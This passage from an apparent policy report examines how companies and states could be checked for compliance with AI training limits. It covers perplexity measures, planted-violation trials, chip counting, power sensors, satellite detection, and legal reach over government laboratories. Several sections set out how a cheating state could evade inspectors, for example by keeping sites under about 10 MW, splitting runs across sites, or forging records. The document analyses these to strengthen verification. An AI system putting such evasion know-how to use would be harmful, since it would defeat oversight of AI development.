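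An outside body could hold a secret text and run every company's pretrained model on it. Two checkers would then get the same score, which would meet the fourth condition for a checkable rule. But a company trying to stay within the limit could still make its model look worse than it is, by handing over an earlier version or by keeping useful data out of pretraining and adding it later. Kaplan considers the measure easy to game for this sort of reason. To catch such tricks, a checker would have to follow the training from inside the company, and Kaplan's reply mentions embedded evaluators.

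Kaplan's objections are strong against using perplexity as the only limit, but Pachocki did not propose that. They don't rule out using it as one of several measures, alongside tests of the finished model. It would be most useful as an early signal, because a developer knows it before reinforcement learning begins.

### Money and staff for the testing bodies

OpenAI's blueprint would let a company release a model untested if CAISI, the American testing body, missed its deadline, so the size of the testing bodies matters. Britain started with far more money. In 2023 its government gave the taskforce that became AISI an initial £100 million (about $125 million), while Congress provided up to $10 million for CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, in the 2024 fiscal year. The British figure was start-up money and the American one covered a single year, so the gap in annual spending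 was smaller than twelve to one. Both figures predate the two bodies' current names and much of their current work.

Embedding evaluators would take few people. METR's assessment used about half a person-year of work. A permanent team of the same size at each of the roughly five frontier labs would need 12 or 13 people, who would cost about $5 million a year even at $400,000 each. Testing would cost more, since it needs computing power, secure facilities and new tests as models outgrow the old ones. Public bodies must also compete with the companies for a small group of experts.

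Lack of access limited METR's work at Anthropic more than lack of staff did, since more people would not have restored the redacted evidence or the canceled check. METR has also carried out pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and relies on companies for access to their models. A public body with a tenth of AISI's money but a legal right to see records might learn more about an unwilling company than a well-funded body that had to ask for them.

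### Testing the checks

The best way to test these checks would be to plant violations and see whether evaluators find them. A company could agree to let a few trusted people backdate a safety test, run a model without logging it or leave an incident out of a report. The evaluators would know violations existed but not how many or where. If they found 18 out of 20, the detection rate would be 90 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 68 to 99 percent. If they found only six, a company could expect to get away with most violations of that kind.

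Two teams working separately could also estimate how many real violations both had missed. Suppose the first finds 12, the second finds 10, and eight are on both lists. The second team found eight of the first team's 12, or two thirds, so its 10 are probably about two thirds of the total. The total would then be about 15, and since the teams found 14 between them, they missed about one. If only three were on both lists, the same reasoning would give a total of 40, of which they found 19 and missed about 21. Biologists use this method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. The estimate will be too low if the company steers both teams away from the same records, so each team would have to choose for itself what to look at.

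Such trials would have to include companies that did not volunteer, because those that invite evaluators in probably have the least to hide. A law could require participation. A simpler trial would be enough for perplexity. Two teams could score several companies' pretrained models on the same secret text, then check whether they got the same ranking and whether it matched what the finished models could do.

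If evaluators missed most planted violations even with the same access as employees, rules on testing and internal use would depend mainly on trusting companies, and legislators would have a reason to prefer limits on something easier to count, such as chips. If evaluators found most of the violations, the main obstacle would be getting that access at companies unwilling to give it.

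## Can one state check another's AI development?

METR could examine Anthropic because Anthropic invited it in, but a state checking a rival has to assume that a capable government may be trying to deceive it. Suppose the United States and China decided that an unrestrained race was too dangerous and agreed that neither would carry out or permit an undeclared training run above 10^26 FLOP. Larger runs would remain legal if declared, so each country would know what the other was building. The rule would apply equally to companies, universities and state laboratories. To check compliance, inspectors would have to count and locate each country's AI chips, confirm what they compute and look for undeclared sites.

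Four reports examine how inspectors might check a state's AI development. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research institute RAND, describes six layers of verification that could back each other up. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues), a report from the University of Oxford, examines which kinds of agreement states could verify now and which they could verify after a few years of work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), MIRI's full report, estimates how long each method would take to develop. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a group of chips can get before inspectors can no longer detect it.

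These reports mostly analyze proposals rather than test them. Miles Brundage worked on both the RAND and Oxford reports, and Aaron Scher worked on both the MIRI and Oxford reports. The reports' agreement is therefore weaker evidence than four separate investigations would provide.

### The size of a forbidden run

By the earlier estimate, a training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 2.9 million chip-days on chips like NVIDIA's H100, the standard for AI training in 2023, so finishing it in 100 days would take about 29,000 chips. Koopmanschap and Barten allow about one kilowatt per chip. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a data center with 5,000 of these chips draws about 6 megawatts (MW), or 1.2 kilowatts per chip. At those rates, the forbidden run would draw between 29 and 35 MW, about as much as 30,000 American homes.

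A government that wanted to cheat could use a smaller site by training for longer. Over 300 days, the same run would need only 9,600 chips and 10 to 12 MW, though the finished model would use methods that were ten months old. Newer chips would also reduce the power needed. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the work chips do per watt grows 1.6 times each year. At that rate, chips three years newer than the H100 could finish the run in 100 days on 7 to 9 MW.

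### Counting and locating the chips

Each country would first declare its AI chips, with their serial numbers, owners and locations. Inspectors would then visit data centers and check a sample against the list. The IAEA checks nuclear material in a similar way. Site operators submit an itemized list of their material, and inspectors compare it with their own measurements. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) considers an equivalent list of AI hardware technically sound but hard to introduce soon, because no international body has the authority to demand one.

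New chips are the easiest to count. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the high-speed memory that AI chips need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 factories that produce cutting-edge AI chips. Inspectors could record each chip as it left the factory and track it until its owner destroyed it. They would need the same access to Chinese factories, and that access matters more as China develops its own chips.

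Chips that companies have already sold are harder to count. Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, which puts the world's stock at 20.2 million frontier AI chips and has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. It attributed about 1.1 million of the rest to China and 3.4 million to other owners, some of them unknown. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. Even then, an agreement signed today would begin with enough untraced chips to carry out about 35 forbidden runs at the same time.

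After the count, inspectors would have to make sure the chips stayed where they were. They could install cameras, put seals on equipment and watch the entrances. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union each kept inspectors permanently at the gates of a missile plant in the other's territory. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of verification methods, rates physical inspection as ready to use now, but labor-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. The review also cites an assessment that the most demanding kind of audit is not yet feasible. Such an audit, which is roughly what a suspicious rival would want, combines short-notice visits with destructive tests of sample hardware and monitoring designed to detect deliberate deception.

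Chips could also help verify their own locations by answering signals from servers around the world. The delay before a chip's reply would limit how far it could be from the server. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers in a millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds would put the chip within 1,000 kilometers. Each chip would prove its identity with a secret digital key. A government that extracted the key could have another device answer in the chip's place while the real one worked somewhere else. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could protect their keys from a determined state, and expect secure versions to take at least two years.

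### How many chips inspectors need to check

Inspectors can check a random sample of chips instead of every one. Suppose a country secretly uses 1 percent of its declared chips for a forbidden run. One random check has a 99 percent chance of missing those chips, and *n* checks have a 0.99^*n* chance of missing them all. Inspectors need 299 checks to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one, because that is when 0.99^*n* first falls below 0.05. The number of checks is almost the same whether the country has 100,000 chips or 10 million.

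The share of misused chips affects the number of checks much more. Inspectors need only 29 checks if 10 percent of the chips are misused, but 2,995 if 0.1 percent are. A country with a larger AI industry is therefore harder to inspect. In a country with a million chips, a forbidden run on 29,000 would occupy 2.9 percent of them, and about 100 checks would probably expose it. In a country with 10 million chips, the same run would occupy 0.29 percent, and inspectors would need about 1,030 checks.

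This calculation assumes that inspectors recognize a misused chip whenever they check one. If they recognized only half, they would need 598 checks instead of 299. They would also have to choose both the chip and the moment at random, because chips can switch between tasks. Even then, the result would apply only to declared chips, so inspectors could check every one of them and still miss a run at a secret site.

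### Confirming what the chips compute

A chip's location does not reveal what it is doing, so inspectors can use compute accounting. They work out how much computing a country's chips could have done, subtract the work they have confirmed, and see whether enough is left over for a forbidden run.

A site with 50,000 chips has 5 million chip-days available in 100 days. The forbidden run needs 2.9 million of them, so inspectors could rule it out at that site by accounting for a little over 2.1 million, or 42 percent. But a government could spread the run across all its sites. In a country with a million chips, inspectors would have to account for all but 2.9 percent of 100 million chip-days, and with 10 million chips, all but 0.29 percent of a billion. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that measurements from outside the chip leave a margin of error within which small violations can go undetected.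 In a country with millions of chips, a frontier training run could be small enough to fall within that margin.

Inspectors would confirm declared work by repeating parts of it. The operator would hand over the code, the data and saved copies of the model from different points in its training. Inspectors would pick a segment at random, run it again on computers they trusted and check that they got nearly the same result. A dishonest operator might be able to forge records that pass this test for work its chips never did. Baker and colleagues list detecting such forgeries among the problems researchers still have to solve.

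#### Power sensors

Sensors could provide a separate check on the operator's records, because training and answering queries draw electricity in different patterns. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this with a sensor clamped to the power supply of one NVIDIA H200 chip, recording 23.4 hours of activity. Software learned what the permitted work looked like and flagged anything that differed from it. It flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second windows that contained training, including training that Kimpson disguised in five ways. When run continuously, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

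This result is better than those of two earlier trials that Kimpson cites, in which software learned from labeled examples of training. In both trials the software detected ordinary training well, but in one its detection rate fell to 43 percent when the training was disguised in a way it had not seen before.

However, Kimpson used one chip and a very small model, and did not adapt the simulated cheat's disguises to the detector. The method also depends on an honest recording of permitted work. When Kimpson slipped a minute and a half of training into the recording that set the alarm level, the monitor missed one kind of disguised training completely and gave no sign that anything was wrong. False alarms would also be a problem at scale, since one every 8.8 hours on each of 29,000 chips would come to almost 80,000 a day. Because a large training run would use all its chips together, inspectors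 might look for thousands of alarms at once, but a trial on one chip cannot show whether that would work.

#### Network devices

Chips that train a model together constantly exchange data, and inspectors could attach devices that record a sample of it. If the traffic did not match the declared work, they would investigate. Baker and colleagues consider weaker versions of these devices easier to add to existing data centers. A device that recorded all the traffic would require manufacturers to redesign the equipment next to the chips, and inspectors would need the keys to any encrypted traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record all the data entering and leaving a declared cluster without a processor that both sides trust. It does not try to solve the problem of undeclared clusters.

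Scher and Thiergart favor the simpler approach of restricting network traffic. Operators would divide their chips into groups of perhaps 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to the outside. A slow connection can carry a chatbot's answers, but not the large volume of corrections that chips exchange when they train a big model together. Inspectors could check the cables and network equipment without seeing any code. The limits would hinder some legitimate services, such as video generation, and would become less effective if developers learned to train models with less communication between chips.

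#### Security features on the chip

The most detailed evidence would come from the chips. A feature called secure boot lets a chip start only with approved system software, and that software could sign a record of every job. But inspectors would be relying on hardware that belongs to the party they suspect. Baker and colleagues note that a graduate student with a laptop broke one of Intel's certified security modules in 2020. They also estimate that replacing 4 million insecure chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

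### Looking for hidden sites

A government could avoid all these checks by never declaring the site. The other country would then have to find it largely through national technical means, which are ways of watching another state without its consent, such as satellites and intelligence.

A site with 29,000 chips would be easy to spot from above if nobody tried to hide it, because it would need large cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program by the researcher Joshua Clymer that identified data centers in satellite images. In its test sample, the program found every data center above 10 MW and missed all four below that size. At 10 MW, or about 10,000 chips, a data center needs cooling towers that look out of place on a fairly small building. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-meter shipping container.

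Electricity records have a similar limit. A steady load of 10 MW stands out from most buildings but not from cryptocurrency mines and some factories, and a load of 0.1 MW could belong to any of millions of ordinary businesses. Deliberate concealment makes detection harder. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could not rule out hidden sites with between 10,000 and 100,000 chips, a range that includes the size of the forbidden run. They caution that their 10 MW figure comes from a single analysis of public images, and that intelligence agencies may do better.

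The people working on a secret project may be easier to find than its buildings. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's first Gemini models. A leak is more likely when more people know about a project. If each person had an independent 1 percent chance of revealing it, the chance of a leak would be 94 percent with 287 people but 26 percent with 30. A government could therefore choose a small, loyal team and watch it closely. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors meet staff regularly and in private, so that nobody stands out by asking for a meeting.

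A government planning to cheat will choose the route with the lowest risk of discovery. If inspectors would catch 95 percent of violations at declared sites but only 30 percent at hidden ones, it would build a hidden site. Under the invented payoffs used earlier to explain why states race, the chance of detection had to exceed one third to deter cheating, so a 30 percent chance would be too low. More monitoring at declared sites would not raise it.

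### What is ready and where the reports disagree

| Method | Readiness | Access required | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and other national technical means | In use now | None | Satellites become unreliable below about 10 MW |
| Physical inspections | Possible now | Entry to declared sites | Labor-intensive, and blind to undeclared sites |
| Chip registry and tracking from the factory | Possible now for new chips | Factories, data centers and sales records | Perhaps a million existing chips are unaccounted for |
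| Compute accounting | Needs further research and a trusted data center | Code, data and models, under strict security | Forged records, and a margin of error that could hide a run |
| Power sensors | Tested on single chips | Sensors on the hardware and an honest reference recording | A corrupted recording can make the monitor fail unnoticed |
| Network devices | Months to three years, depending on the estimate | Data center equipment, and perhaps encryption keys | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
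| On-chip features | Basic versions exist; secure ones may take two to five years | Control over chip design, or replacement of old chips | States may be able to break them |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Possible now | Regular private contact with staff | A small, loyal team may keep the secret |

Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data center computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. The other reports are broadly compatible with this, but differ on how quickly the equipment could be ready and which parts of the system inspectors could rely on.

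Harack and colleagues think engineers might design, build and install devices outside the chips in as little as several months. Scher and Thiergart expect a secure processor attached to each chip to take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and install. The two estimates cover different devices, and a simple network recorder should take less time than a tamper-proof box. But Baker and colleagues note that precise monitoring might require a device for every AI chip in a data center, or millions of devices. Several months therefore seems realistic for a pilot but not for installing devices across two countries.

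The reports also disagree about existing chips. Harack and colleagues think verification could start quickly by using the security features already on some leading chips. Baker and colleagues expect those features to have flaws that a state could exploit, and Scher and Thiergart also doubt their security. Past successful attacks support these doubts.

The positions are reversed on whistleblowers and interviews. Baker and colleagues treat them as layers that could in principle verify an agreement without other methods, but say their reliability is unclear. Harack and colleagues consider them less suitable for verifying an agreement alone. An agreement signed next year would still have to depend on them, along with inspections and intelligence, because little else would be ready.

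Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic than the others about declared sites, where they expect monitoring to work because inspectors could have the power cut off as a last resort. Cutting the power would stop everything at the site along with the violation, so a government would be unlikely to accept it except in an emergency. Their conclusion that hidden sites are the weakest point is more convincing. It fits Scher and Thiergart's advice to track chips from the factory, because a secret building is useless without chips.

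### How long a fixed limit would work

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 estimate that the amount needed falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, the capabilities of a 10^26 FLOP model would soon be within reach of much smaller sites:

| Years after signing | FLOP needed for the same capabilities | H100-type chips needed for 100 days |
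|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 29,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 9,600 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3,200 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1,100 |

Within a year, a site able to produce the same model would be at the limit of what satellites can reliably detect. The decline may now be faster, because AI systems do much more of the research than they did in 2024. If the yearly factor were nine, the second year's figures would apply after only one year.

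The parties could lower the limit as methods improved, but they would then have to monitor more sites, including smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements, four of which set a limit on training. The limits ranged from 10^27 FLOP, which would take about 290,000 chips for 100 days, to 10^24 FLOP, which would take about 290 chips for the same time. The proposal with the lowest limit would also require monitoring groups of chips equivalent to as few as 16 H100s.

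Better methods also help law-abiding developers, and those with the most chips should still be able to build the most capable models. A fixed limit might therefore stay useful for longer if the agreement was only meant to keep either side from gaining a decisive lead. It would be much less useful against a danger that does not depend on who is ahead, such as a model that can guide a novice through making a biological weapon. Baker and colleagues conclude that verification cannot indefinitely prevent such capabilities from spreading, and they see verification's role as giving governments time to understand new capabilities and prepare defenses.

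#### Training across many sites

A government could also split a training run among several data centers. Google trained its first Gemini Ultra model across more than one, so this works at least between well-connected sites. Scher and Thiergart suppose that spreading a run over 20 distant sites might cost 30 percent more, which a state could easily afford. With the same penalty, the run in this example would need about 38,000 chips. Eight sites with 4,700 chips each would be enough, and each would draw less than 6 MW.

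Satellites might miss all eight sites. A chip registry would do better, because the government would still have to obtain 38,000 chips without anyone noticing. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that training across many sites will become easy, and still expect data center rules to be verifiable within a few years. But their plan extends monitoring to small data centers, so it would be more intrusive and expensive than one that covered only the largest.

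#### Stolen weights

A government that stole a finished model could copy the weights onto storage devices and run the model on a modest number of chips without breaking the rule on training. Adapting the model would take far less computation than the original developer used. One proposal that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed limits such additional training to 10^23 FLOP, which 29 chips could perform in 100 days.

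The agreement could follow California's law and count a model's original training together with later changes, so that adapting a stolen frontier model would be a violation. Inspectors would still have almost no chance of detecting this. Scher and Thiergart therefore want developers to keep the weights of powerful models in a few highly secure locations. They warn that protection against the most capable states could take years to build. An agreement on training would also do nothing about a powerful open-weight model, which anyone could download.

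### Secrecy

The information that would best prove compliance is also what governments most want to protect. An inspector who can read training code may learn how to build a better model, and one with access to the weights could copy the model itself. Military data centers hold other secrets. A list of sites could also help an adversary choose targets, though Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

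Harack and colleagues propose a way for inspectors to check a data center's work without seeing the underlying data. Equipment in each data center would produce a short digital fingerprint of the data and code that the chips used. The fingerprint would not reveal the contents, but any later change to them would produce a different fingerprint. The operator would then send the actual data, encrypted, to a neutral data center that both countries had built and guarded together. Computers there would check that the data matched the fingerprint, test whether the work broke the rule, and give inspectors only the result.

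No such data center exists, and each country would need to be sure that the other had not tampered with it. Sensors and network devices raise the same problem, since they could be used for spying or sabotage. Baker and colleagues suggest that both countries use the same simple, published designs and take apart a random sample of the devices. This is more practical for a power sensor than for an advanced processor, because inspecting a processor completely destroys it.

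Governments could avoid some of these conflicts by keeping AI chips away from other sensitive equipment, as both Harack et al. and Scher and Thiergart recommend. This would be cheap if planned into new data centers but expensive to do later. However, armed forces will want some chips on their own bases, and a country that exempted those bases from inspection would leave an obvious place for a forbidden run.

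### What arms control has achieved

Four treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons show which of these tasks inspectors have managed before. Inspectors have been much better at dealing with what states declared than with what they hid.

#### Nuclear safeguards

The IAEA compares what a state reports with what inspectors find and with outside information, such as trade data, satellite images and news reports. Krawec attributes much of the system's success to this cross-checking. But before 1991, inspectors were visiting declared sites in Iraq while the government secretly tried to enrich uranium for a bomb. After this effort was discovered, the IAEA gained wider access in countries that agreed to an additional protocol.

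The IAEA also has much less access in nuclear-armed states. Countries that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must place all their peaceful nuclear material under safeguards. The five nuclear-armed members choose which civilian sites to offer for inspection, the IAEA inspects only some of those, and their weapons programs are exempt. If the United States and China, which are both in this group, negotiated the same exemption for AI, inspectors would see their companies' data centers but not their military ones, and the agreement would not cover the developers most able to keep their work secret.

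#### New START

New START limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons from 2011 until it expired in February 2026. Each country could inspect the other's bases up to 18 times a year. The two countries also exchanged data on their missiles and bombers, each of which had its own identifying number, and promised not to interfere with each other's satellites. The treaty therefore gave inspectors access to the armed forces of nuclear powers, while the IAEA has no such access.

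A chip registry would work on the same principle. A single missile or chip missing from the list would be evidence of a violation, so a modest number of inspections could deter a large violation. But chip inspectors may also have to establish what the chips had been used for, which New START inspectors never had to do with missiles. The New START inspections also depended on both states' continued consent. They stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023.

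#### Chemical weapons inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is a closer parallel for AI because many chemicals, like AI, have both peaceful and military uses. Its inspectors visit commercial plants as well as military sites. A plant can protect trade secrets by covering equipment or restricting where inspectors go, as long as it shows in another way that it is complying. Inspections of AI data centers could follow similar rules.

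By 2023, inspectors had confirmed the destruction of more than 72,000 metric tons of declared chemical weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention has been less effective against undeclared ones. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up the stockpile it declared, but international investigators later concluded that its forces used chemical weapons in 2017 and 2018. Any member may demand a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site in another member's territory, but none ever has. A right to inspect hidden AI sites might also go unused if governments feared the political consequences of a false accusation.

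#### The Soviet biological weapons program

The Biological Weapons Convention has banned biological weapons since 1975 but includes no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded a secret weapons program that employed tens of thousands of people and hid much of its work under the cover of civilian research. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but could not prove it from outside. Firm evidence came a decade later, when Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist, defected to Britain. Russia admitted to the program in 1992.

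This case is a warning against relying on whistleblowers, because the same fear, loyalty and surveillance affected everyone involved, and most of them knew only part of the program. It also shows that national technical means are limited when a forbidden activity looks like a legal one from outside. A secret training run would also look legal from outside, and it could be over in 100 days.

### Trials that would settle feasibility

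*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 24, 2026) concludes that the available methods vary in maturity and need more research and testing. Baker and colleagues recommend pilot projects first, then attacks by the best available experts, and only then mass production. Each stage of the imagined agreement would need its own trial.

Several companies could test methods for counting and locating chips by registering 100,000 chips and having a trusted team secretly move 1,000 of them. Inspectors making 299 random checks should find at least one missing chip 95 percent of the time. If they did much worse over repeated trials, the fault would lie in the serial numbers, the seals or the inspectors' access.

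A test of whether inspectors can tell what chips are doing would need an operator with several thousand chips working together, full knowledge of the detection method and time to adapt to it. Kimpson's trial had none of these. In the new test, each hidden run could last a few hours. If inspectors caught 59 out of 59, they could be 95 percent confident of catching at least 95 percent of similar attempts. The new test should also record how much computing inspectors failed to account for. An error of 10 percent would be far too large in a country with a million chips, because the forbidden run would take up only 2.9 percent of the country's computing.

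Governments could use real buildings to test whether analysts can find hidden AI sites. One team would choose 20 AI sites of between 1 and 30 MW, disguise half of them, and give analysts satellite images and electricity records for the surrounding region. If the analysts found sites of 30 MW but missed those of 5 MW, governments could expect to detect a training run at one large site but not the same run split across eight smaller ones. They would then need to track chips from the factory before relying on a limit.

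The United States and China would both need to test the monitoring devices by attacking them. An intelligence agency from either country might keep a flaw secret to use later, so a device that passed their tests could still be unsafe. Independent researchers would also have to attack the same devices, with large rewards for publishing what they found.

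## Do the rules reach government laboratories?

An international agreement could cover every large group of chips in a country, whoever used them. Domestic rules are narrower. The New York and Illinois laws don't cover laboratories that a government runs itself. All three state laws may cover the private contractors that run most US national laboratories, but federal courts would probably stop a state from enforcing its law at those laboratories.

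This gap has had little effect so far, because governments mostly use frontier models that companies trained. But the US government owns computers that could train a frontier model, and since June its policy has explicitly allowed security agencies to develop AI themselves.

### What government laboratories do now

The state laws put duties on whoever trains a model. Under New York's act, a company that only uses, licenses or hosts other developers' models is not a frontier developer, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. If an agency runs a company's model, the duties stay with the company.

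American defense and intelligence agencies are mainly users of frontier AI. They have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Since March 2025 the Pentagon has also used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. Anthropic cannot directly see what the Pentagon does with the models, which weakens the protection provided by the company's own duties. For example, California requires developers to report critical incidents once they discover them, but Anthropic might never discover an incident on a classified network.

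The Energy Department owns 17 national laboratories, and contractors run all but one. Its Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025, is meant to combine the laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data to train AI models for research. Some laboratories also run models built by private companies. In January 2025, for example, OpenAI agreed to put one of its reasoning models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos.

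Nobody has publicly shown that a US government laboratory has trained a model using more than 10^26 FLOP. Argonne National Laboratory's AuroraGPT project began with a model of 7 billion parameters. Training a model of that size on 2 trillion tokens takes about 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the threshold.

The laboratories have the hardware for much larger runs. El Capitan, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, has about 44,000 processors, each capable of nearly 10^15 operations a second at the precision that developers use for training. At 40 percent efficiency, it would need about 67 days to reach 10^26 operations. El Capitan was built to simulate nuclear weapons, so its managers would have to put that work aside for two months. Argonne's planned Solstice system, with 100,000 newer NVIDIA chips, could do the same run in about two weeks.

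In China, state-backed institutes train their own models and adapt those of private companies. The Shanghai AI Laboratory built its 2025 model Intern-S1 by further training Qwen3, an open-weight model from Alibaba. Qwen3's original training and the laboratory's further training together took roughly 5.4 × 10^24 operations, about a twentieth of the American threshold. Researchers linked to the Chinese military's Academy of Military Science used far less computation to adapt an early version of Meta's Llama for intelligence work.

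Public bodies elsewhere have trained large models from scratch. In 2025, two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing center released Apertus, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. Its training run was the same size as the one in Koonin's weather-forecast example, about a sixteenth of the American threshold. More public laboratories may reach the threshold as computing gets cheaper. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed it today, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

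### Who counts as a developer

| Rule | Words that set its scope | Does it cover a government-run laboratory? |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | A "person", which the act does not define | Not a federal one; unclear for state bodies |
| New York RAISE Act | Individuals, companies and "any other nongovernmental organization" | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | The same phrase as New York | No |
| EU AI Act | Providers, including public authorities, but not systems "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" | Only for a model it places on the market |
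| Council of Europe AI convention | Public authorities and private bodies acting for them, with exclusions for defense and national security | Partly, for civilian work |
| China's 2023 generative AI measures | Services offered to the public in mainland China | Only if it offers such a service |

#### The state laws

The New York and Illinois acts both list limited liability companies among the "persons" they cover. Such companies run several national laboratories, including Brookhaven in New York and Argonne in Illinois. On their face, the acts therefore cover those companies, even though they work for the federal government.

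New York's act also exempts Empire AI, a state-backed computing consortium, and accredited colleges and universities in the state to the extent that they are doing academic research on AI models. A university that sold a frontier model as a commercial product could lose the exemption for that work. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* points out that California has no equivalent. Stanford, a private university, would therefore be a frontier developer if it trained a large enough model. The University of California is a harder case because it is a public body, and California courts often interpret "person" to exclude public agencies when including them would interfere with their sovereign powers.

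The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) mentions national laboratories only as possible members of a body planning a public computing cluster. Two other provisions weaken the act where the federal government is involved. The definition of "catastrophic risk" excludes risk from "lawful activity of the federal government", an exclusion that New York and Illinois copied. The act also does not apply when it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer.

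The exclusion for lawful activity clearly covers deaths the armed forces cause by using a model lawfully in war. Whether the exclusion covers accidents is less clear. If a model escaped from a federal laboratory during lawful research, the government could argue that the risk came from its lawful activity, while a state could answer that the escape was not a government activity. No court appears to have settled the question.

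#### European and Chinese rules

The EU AI Act's exclusion for defense and national security depends on a system's purpose and applies "regardless of the type of entity" behind it. The Act therefore does not cover a company's purely military system but can cover a ministry's civilian one. The exclusion refers to AI systems, so its effect on the separate duties for general-purpose models is less clear. Article 2 also excludes models developed and put into service only for scientific research, and most research and testing before a model reaches the market. The Act would therefore not cover a public laboratory that trained a frontier model and used it only for research, even if its work had no connection with defense.

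The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, takes the opposite starting point from New York. Governments that join must apply it to their own public authorities and to private bodies acting for them, but have more choice about how to deal with other companies. The convention completely excludes national defense, along with most research on systems that are not yet available for use. It also lets a government exempt activities that protect its national security interests, provided they respect international law and democratic institutions. The convention is about human rights and democracy, and it sets no safety tests for frontier models.

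China's measures do not cover models that the public cannot use, but state ownership alone does not exempt a developer. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Chinese Academy of Sciences were among the first organizations to get approval for public chatbots in August 2023, alongside companies such as Baidu.

### Intergovernmental immunity

The US Constitution makes federal law supreme, and courts have concluded that states may not control the federal government's operations. This doctrine, called intergovernmental immunity, goes back to 1819, when the Supreme Court stopped Maryland from taxing a national bank. A state law is invalid if it regulates the federal government directly, or if it discriminates against the government or those who work with it.

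Contractors have less protection from state law than federal agencies do. In *United States v. New Mexico* (1982), the Supreme Court let New Mexico tax companies that worked for the Energy Department at its laboratories, even though the department ultimately paid the bill. But in *United States v. Washington* (2022), the Court struck down a Washington law that made it easier for federal contract workers at the Hanford nuclear site to claim compensation, because the law singled out the federal government and its contractors.

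The most relevant case for AI is *Goodyear Atomic Corp. v. Miller* (1988), about a privately run federal uranium plant in Ohio. The Supreme Court said that states cannot directly regulate a federally owned facility performing a federal function, even when a contractor does the work, unless Congress clearly allows it. Ohio won because Congress had allowed such regulation for workplace injuries.

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory is run by Lawrence Livermore National Security, a limited liability company whose partners include Bechtel and the University of California. If the laboratory trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP on its El Capitan supercomputer, California could argue that the company is a "person" who has trained a frontier model. The company would probably also be a large developer, since the laboratory spends about $3 billion a year, though the company might dispute whether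 federal reimbursements count as revenue.

The act does not discriminate, because it treats the operator like any other developer. Direct regulation is the bigger problem. California would require a nuclear weapons laboratory to write a safety framework, follow it and pay penalties for departing from it. Under *Goodyear*, a court would probably find that this regulates how a federal facility does its work, which Congress has not authorized. In 2014 a federal appeals court struck down a California law because it regulated how Boeing cleaned up a former nuclear research site for the Energy Department.

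California might have a better chance of enforcing a small part of the act, such as the duty to report critical incidents in confidence. But the federal contract might forbid the operator to give classified information to a state agency, in which case the act would not apply to the extent of the conflict. The act lets developers redact published documents for national security, so a court could find no strict conflict if a redacted document would satisfy both California and the Energy Department.

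The result would change if Livermore worked with a company that later released the model. Selling a commercial product is not a federal function, so the company's own duties would apply if it had used enough computation to count as a developer. States can regulate some of what comes out of a federal laboratory, but probably not the training inside it. Only Congress can reliably subject that training to rules, either by writing federal ones or by giving states permission to regulate, as it has done in several pollution laws.

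### What NSPM-11 requires of security agencies

American security agencies follow the president's instructions in place of the frontier laws. Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on June 5, three days after Executive Order 14409. The memorandum covers the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other bodies that develop or use national security systems, which would include the Energy Department's nuclear weapons work.

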